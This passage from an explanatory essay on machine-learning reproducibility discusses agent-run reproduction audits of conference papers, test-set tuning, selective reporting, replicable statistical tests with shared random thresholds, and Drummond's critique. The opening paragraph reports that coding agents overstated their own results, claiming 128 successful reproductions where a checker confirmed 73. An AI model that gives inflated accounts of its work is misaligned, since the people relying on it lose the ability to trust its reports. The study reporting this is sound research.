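Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so more computing time alone would not have made most of them succeed. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. The agents also judged their own work poorly. They claimed 128 successes, but the checker confirmed only 73. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so other current agents may succeed more often.

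In another 76 runs, the agents followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody reproduced the same papers by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many of these misses were caused by the agents and how many by different seeds or hardware. If the algorithm had a proven bound on ρ, that would help separate these causes.

A larger audit had similar results. SAI, a company that reviews research, used agents to check all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026, another leading conference. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, SAI completed 105 full reproductions. More than 40% of the claims held up in only 34 papers, and more than 80% held up in only eight. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims.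 With either total, more than 80% of the claims held up in fewer than 9% of papers.

In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a public challenge in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the same conference in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and a full reproduction of 266, or 12%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some claims that teams reported as false turned out to be correct. A single failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that a paper is wrong.

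These percentages are not comparable, since one study counts a single central result and another counts every claim. They also have little to do with ρ-replicability, which concerns only fresh data from the same source. Most of the attempts reran code or rewrote it for the original data, which tests whether a paper describes its experiment correctly, not whether the finding would hold on fresh data.

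### Which failures ρ-replicability would prevent

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues found code for 87 of 100 randomly chosen papers, but only eight had code that produced every result the audit traced. Sometimes the code does something other than what the paper describes. 程 describes a paper that said it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released version had trained 6.31%. Four of the papers that SAI audited relied on models that are no longer online.

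ρ-replicability does not help when code is missing. It even adds to what a paper must disclose, because a second team needs the seed and has to know how the program uses it. Ordinary reproduction often manages without: in four of the studies that Gundersen and colleagues attempted, the seed or the random number generator was unspecified, and they reproduced all four at least in part. Missing data is less of an obstacle to a replicable algorithm, provided that the second team can draw a new sample from the same distribution.

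A model trained at one hospital may fail at another, where doctors record different things, or at the same hospital a few years later. McDermott and colleagues found that only about 19% of papers on machine learning for health used more than one dataset, compared with 83% in computer vision and 66% in language processing. ρ-replicability gives no guarantee when the distribution changes, so the health papers would still need data from several institutions.

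Whether replicability helps with leakage depends on what leaks. If the data contain a clue like the word "junk", replicability only ensures that everyone learns to use it. If test examples leak into the training data, a learner that memorises them gets a perfect score on those examples, but a replicable learner gains little from them, as the generalisation bound given earlier implies.

Tuning on the test set can inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose a team tries 100 settings for an email filter, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and reports the one that scores highest on 1,000 test emails. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 points. If the errors are unrelated, the best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the team reports roughly 92.4%. On new emails, the filter's accuracy is still 90%. McDermott and colleagues cite a real case in which published models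 for the ImageNet image collection consistently did worse on other random splits of the same collection.

Making the training replicable would not solve this. Two teams would get the same 100 filters, but each would pick the one that happened to suit its own test set. The replicability guarantee would have to cover the entire procedure, including the choice of settings. The final filter would then hardly depend on the test emails, and its test score would have only a small probability of being far too high. A simpler solution is to keep another test set that nobody uses until the end.

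Impagliazzo and colleagues emphasise the problem of selective reporting when they introduce their definition. Suppose a team makes 20 independent comparisons with no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the team publishes only a comparison that produced a false alarm, a second study has a 5% chance of confirming it.

If each comparison is ρ-replicable with ρ = 0.001, the probability that any of the 20 answers would change on a new sample with the same seed is at most 2%. A rerun will therefore probably confirm whichever answer the team selects, so the team can no longer benefit from accidents of its sample. It can still benefit from a convenient seed, or from an analysis that answers the wrong question. Readers also can't tell from the guarantee how many comparisons the team left out, and for that they depend on how results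 are published. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces an official conference track for reproducibility work, where replications are welcome whether or not they confirm the original claims.

A study's power is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. Small samples reduce power and lead to studies that contradict each other. A learning algorithm cannot be both accurate and replicable on a small sample, so requiring both forces a team to collect more data. Most of the benefit comes from the extra data, which would also improve an ordinary test.

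### When the output is the finding

Many studies end with a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no result. The algorithm's output is then the study's finding, and ρ-replicability means that two studies reach the same conclusion.

Suppose two teams each compare filters A and B on 900 emails. Exactly one filter is right on about 9% of emails, so the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Each team reports that A is better if the difference exceeds 1.645 points, which limits false alarms to 5% when the filters are equally good. If A's true lead is exactly 1.645 points, each team has a 50% chance of reporting that A is better (50% power). Exactly one team does so with probability 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. Even at 80% power, a common target, the teams disagree 32% of the time.

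These disagreements can look worse than they are. One team may measure a lead of 1.2 points and the other 2.1. These measurements agree well given the standard errors, and the teams reach opposite conclusions only because of the cut-off.

The teams can avoid most of these conflicts by drawing a shared threshold T, uniformly from a range of width w, before they collect data. Their verdicts then differ only if T falls between their estimates X₁ and X₂. Given the estimates, this has probability at most |X₁ − X₂|/w. If both estimates are normally distributed around the true lead with standard error σ, their difference has standard deviation √2·σ, and its average absolute size is 2σ/√π. Hence

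$$\Pr[\text{the verdicts differ}]\;\le\;\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{w}\;\approx\;1.13\,\frac{\sigma}{w}.$$

For thresholds between 2 and 6 points, w is 4 points. With 900 emails per team, the bound is 28%; with 90,000, where σ is 0.1 points, it is 2.8%. The bound holds for every true lead, including those for which a fixed cut-off gives contradictory verdicts half of the time. Aamand and colleagues stress a related advantage of replicable tests, which must give stable answers even when the data fit neither hypothesis. An ordinary test has guarantees only if one of its two hypotheses describes the data, and real data may fit neither.

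The drawback is that a verdict may depend mostly on the draw of T. Suppose A's true lead is 3 points and each team has 90,000 emails. Practically every team reports that A is better if T is 2.4, but practically none does if T is 4.1. The lead is 30 standard errors, so there is no real doubt that A is better, yet about three in four draws lead to a negative verdict. Two teams that draw T separately disagree 3/8 of the time. A cleverer test cannot avoid the draw, since every replicable test is equivalent to one with a shared random threshold, as noted earlier.

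A negative verdict therefore means only that the teams found no lead above T, not that A is no better than B. The verdict is easier to interpret if the report includes the threshold, as in "A leads by more than 2.4 points". Most readers will also want the estimate and its standard error, so that they can apply their own threshold or combine studies. The teams' estimates will not match exactly, but they do not have to. A shared verdict is most useful when a decision depends on it, such as which experiment to run next, because teams with opposite verdicts would then choose differently.

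The random threshold also makes small effects harder to detect. To keep disagreement at 5%, the threshold's range must be about 23 standard errors wide. If the range starts at 1.645 standard errors, so that no draw allows more than 5% false alarms, it ends at about 24. A true lead must then be about 25 standard errors for the test to have at least 80% power on every draw. An ordinary test has that power at 2.5 standard errors, so the replicable test needs roughly 100 times as much data to detect the same lead.

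### Drummond's objection

In the 2009 workshop paper *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, Drummond swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to argue that machine learning researchers could not make their results reproducible just by sharing all their code. Drummond called exact repetition the weakest way to reproduce a result and argued that one should "replicate the result not the experiment", because a second experiment is more convincing the more it differs from the first.

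Drummond's example is the speed of light. In the 1670s Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred other explanations, based on Jupiter's orbit and its moons. Repeating the same observations would not have ruled these out. James Bradley's work of 1729 convinced most scientists. It relied on small shifts in the apparent positions of stars, which had nothing to do with Jupiter.

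Suppose that, after a first positive study, a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the effect is real, a 20% chance that a programming error produced it, and a 10% chance that it was an accident of the sample. A rerun with the same code and data gives the same result in all three cases, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. If a second team applies the same code to new data, a real effect or a programming error will produce the result again, assuming ample data, but an accident will do so only 5% of the time. If the result does appear again, the chance that the effect is real rises to 0.7/0.905, or 77%. If the second team also writes its own code, and a result caused by the original error has only a 5% chance of appearing again, the chance rises to 0.7/0.715, or 98%.

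Defenders of ρ-replicability can answer that their definition does not describe the exact repetition Drummond criticised, since the second team must collect new data. In the calculation, that corresponds to 77% rather than 70%. But they must concede the rest of his criticism, because the second team uses the same algorithm and seed and so repeats any error in the algorithm.

Replicability makes deliberate changes to a method more informative. Suppose a second team rewrites an ordinary learner from its description, trains it on new data and gets a different output. The new code might have caused the difference, but new data alone would often have caused one too. With a ρ-replicable learner, new data rarely causes a mismatch, so if both programs use the shared seed in the same way, a mismatch probably means that they are not equivalent. The team could then change one part of the method at a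 time and see which changes affect the output.

The recent audits suggest that checking code has uses besides catching fraud. Drummond doubted that exact repetition was worth the trouble because he thought it would at best catch fraud, which he considered rare. However, Iversen and colleagues' system reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers, mostly incomplete code and mismatches between the code and the paper. Machine learning researchers reviewed 120 of these reports and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect. Such discrepancies can arise without dishonesty, and readers can't notice them from the published description alone.

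Two teams can produce identical output only if they compute the same kind of object. Bradley measured the positions of stars and Rømer the times of eclipses, so their results could not have matched as the definition requires, even though they supported the same conclusion.
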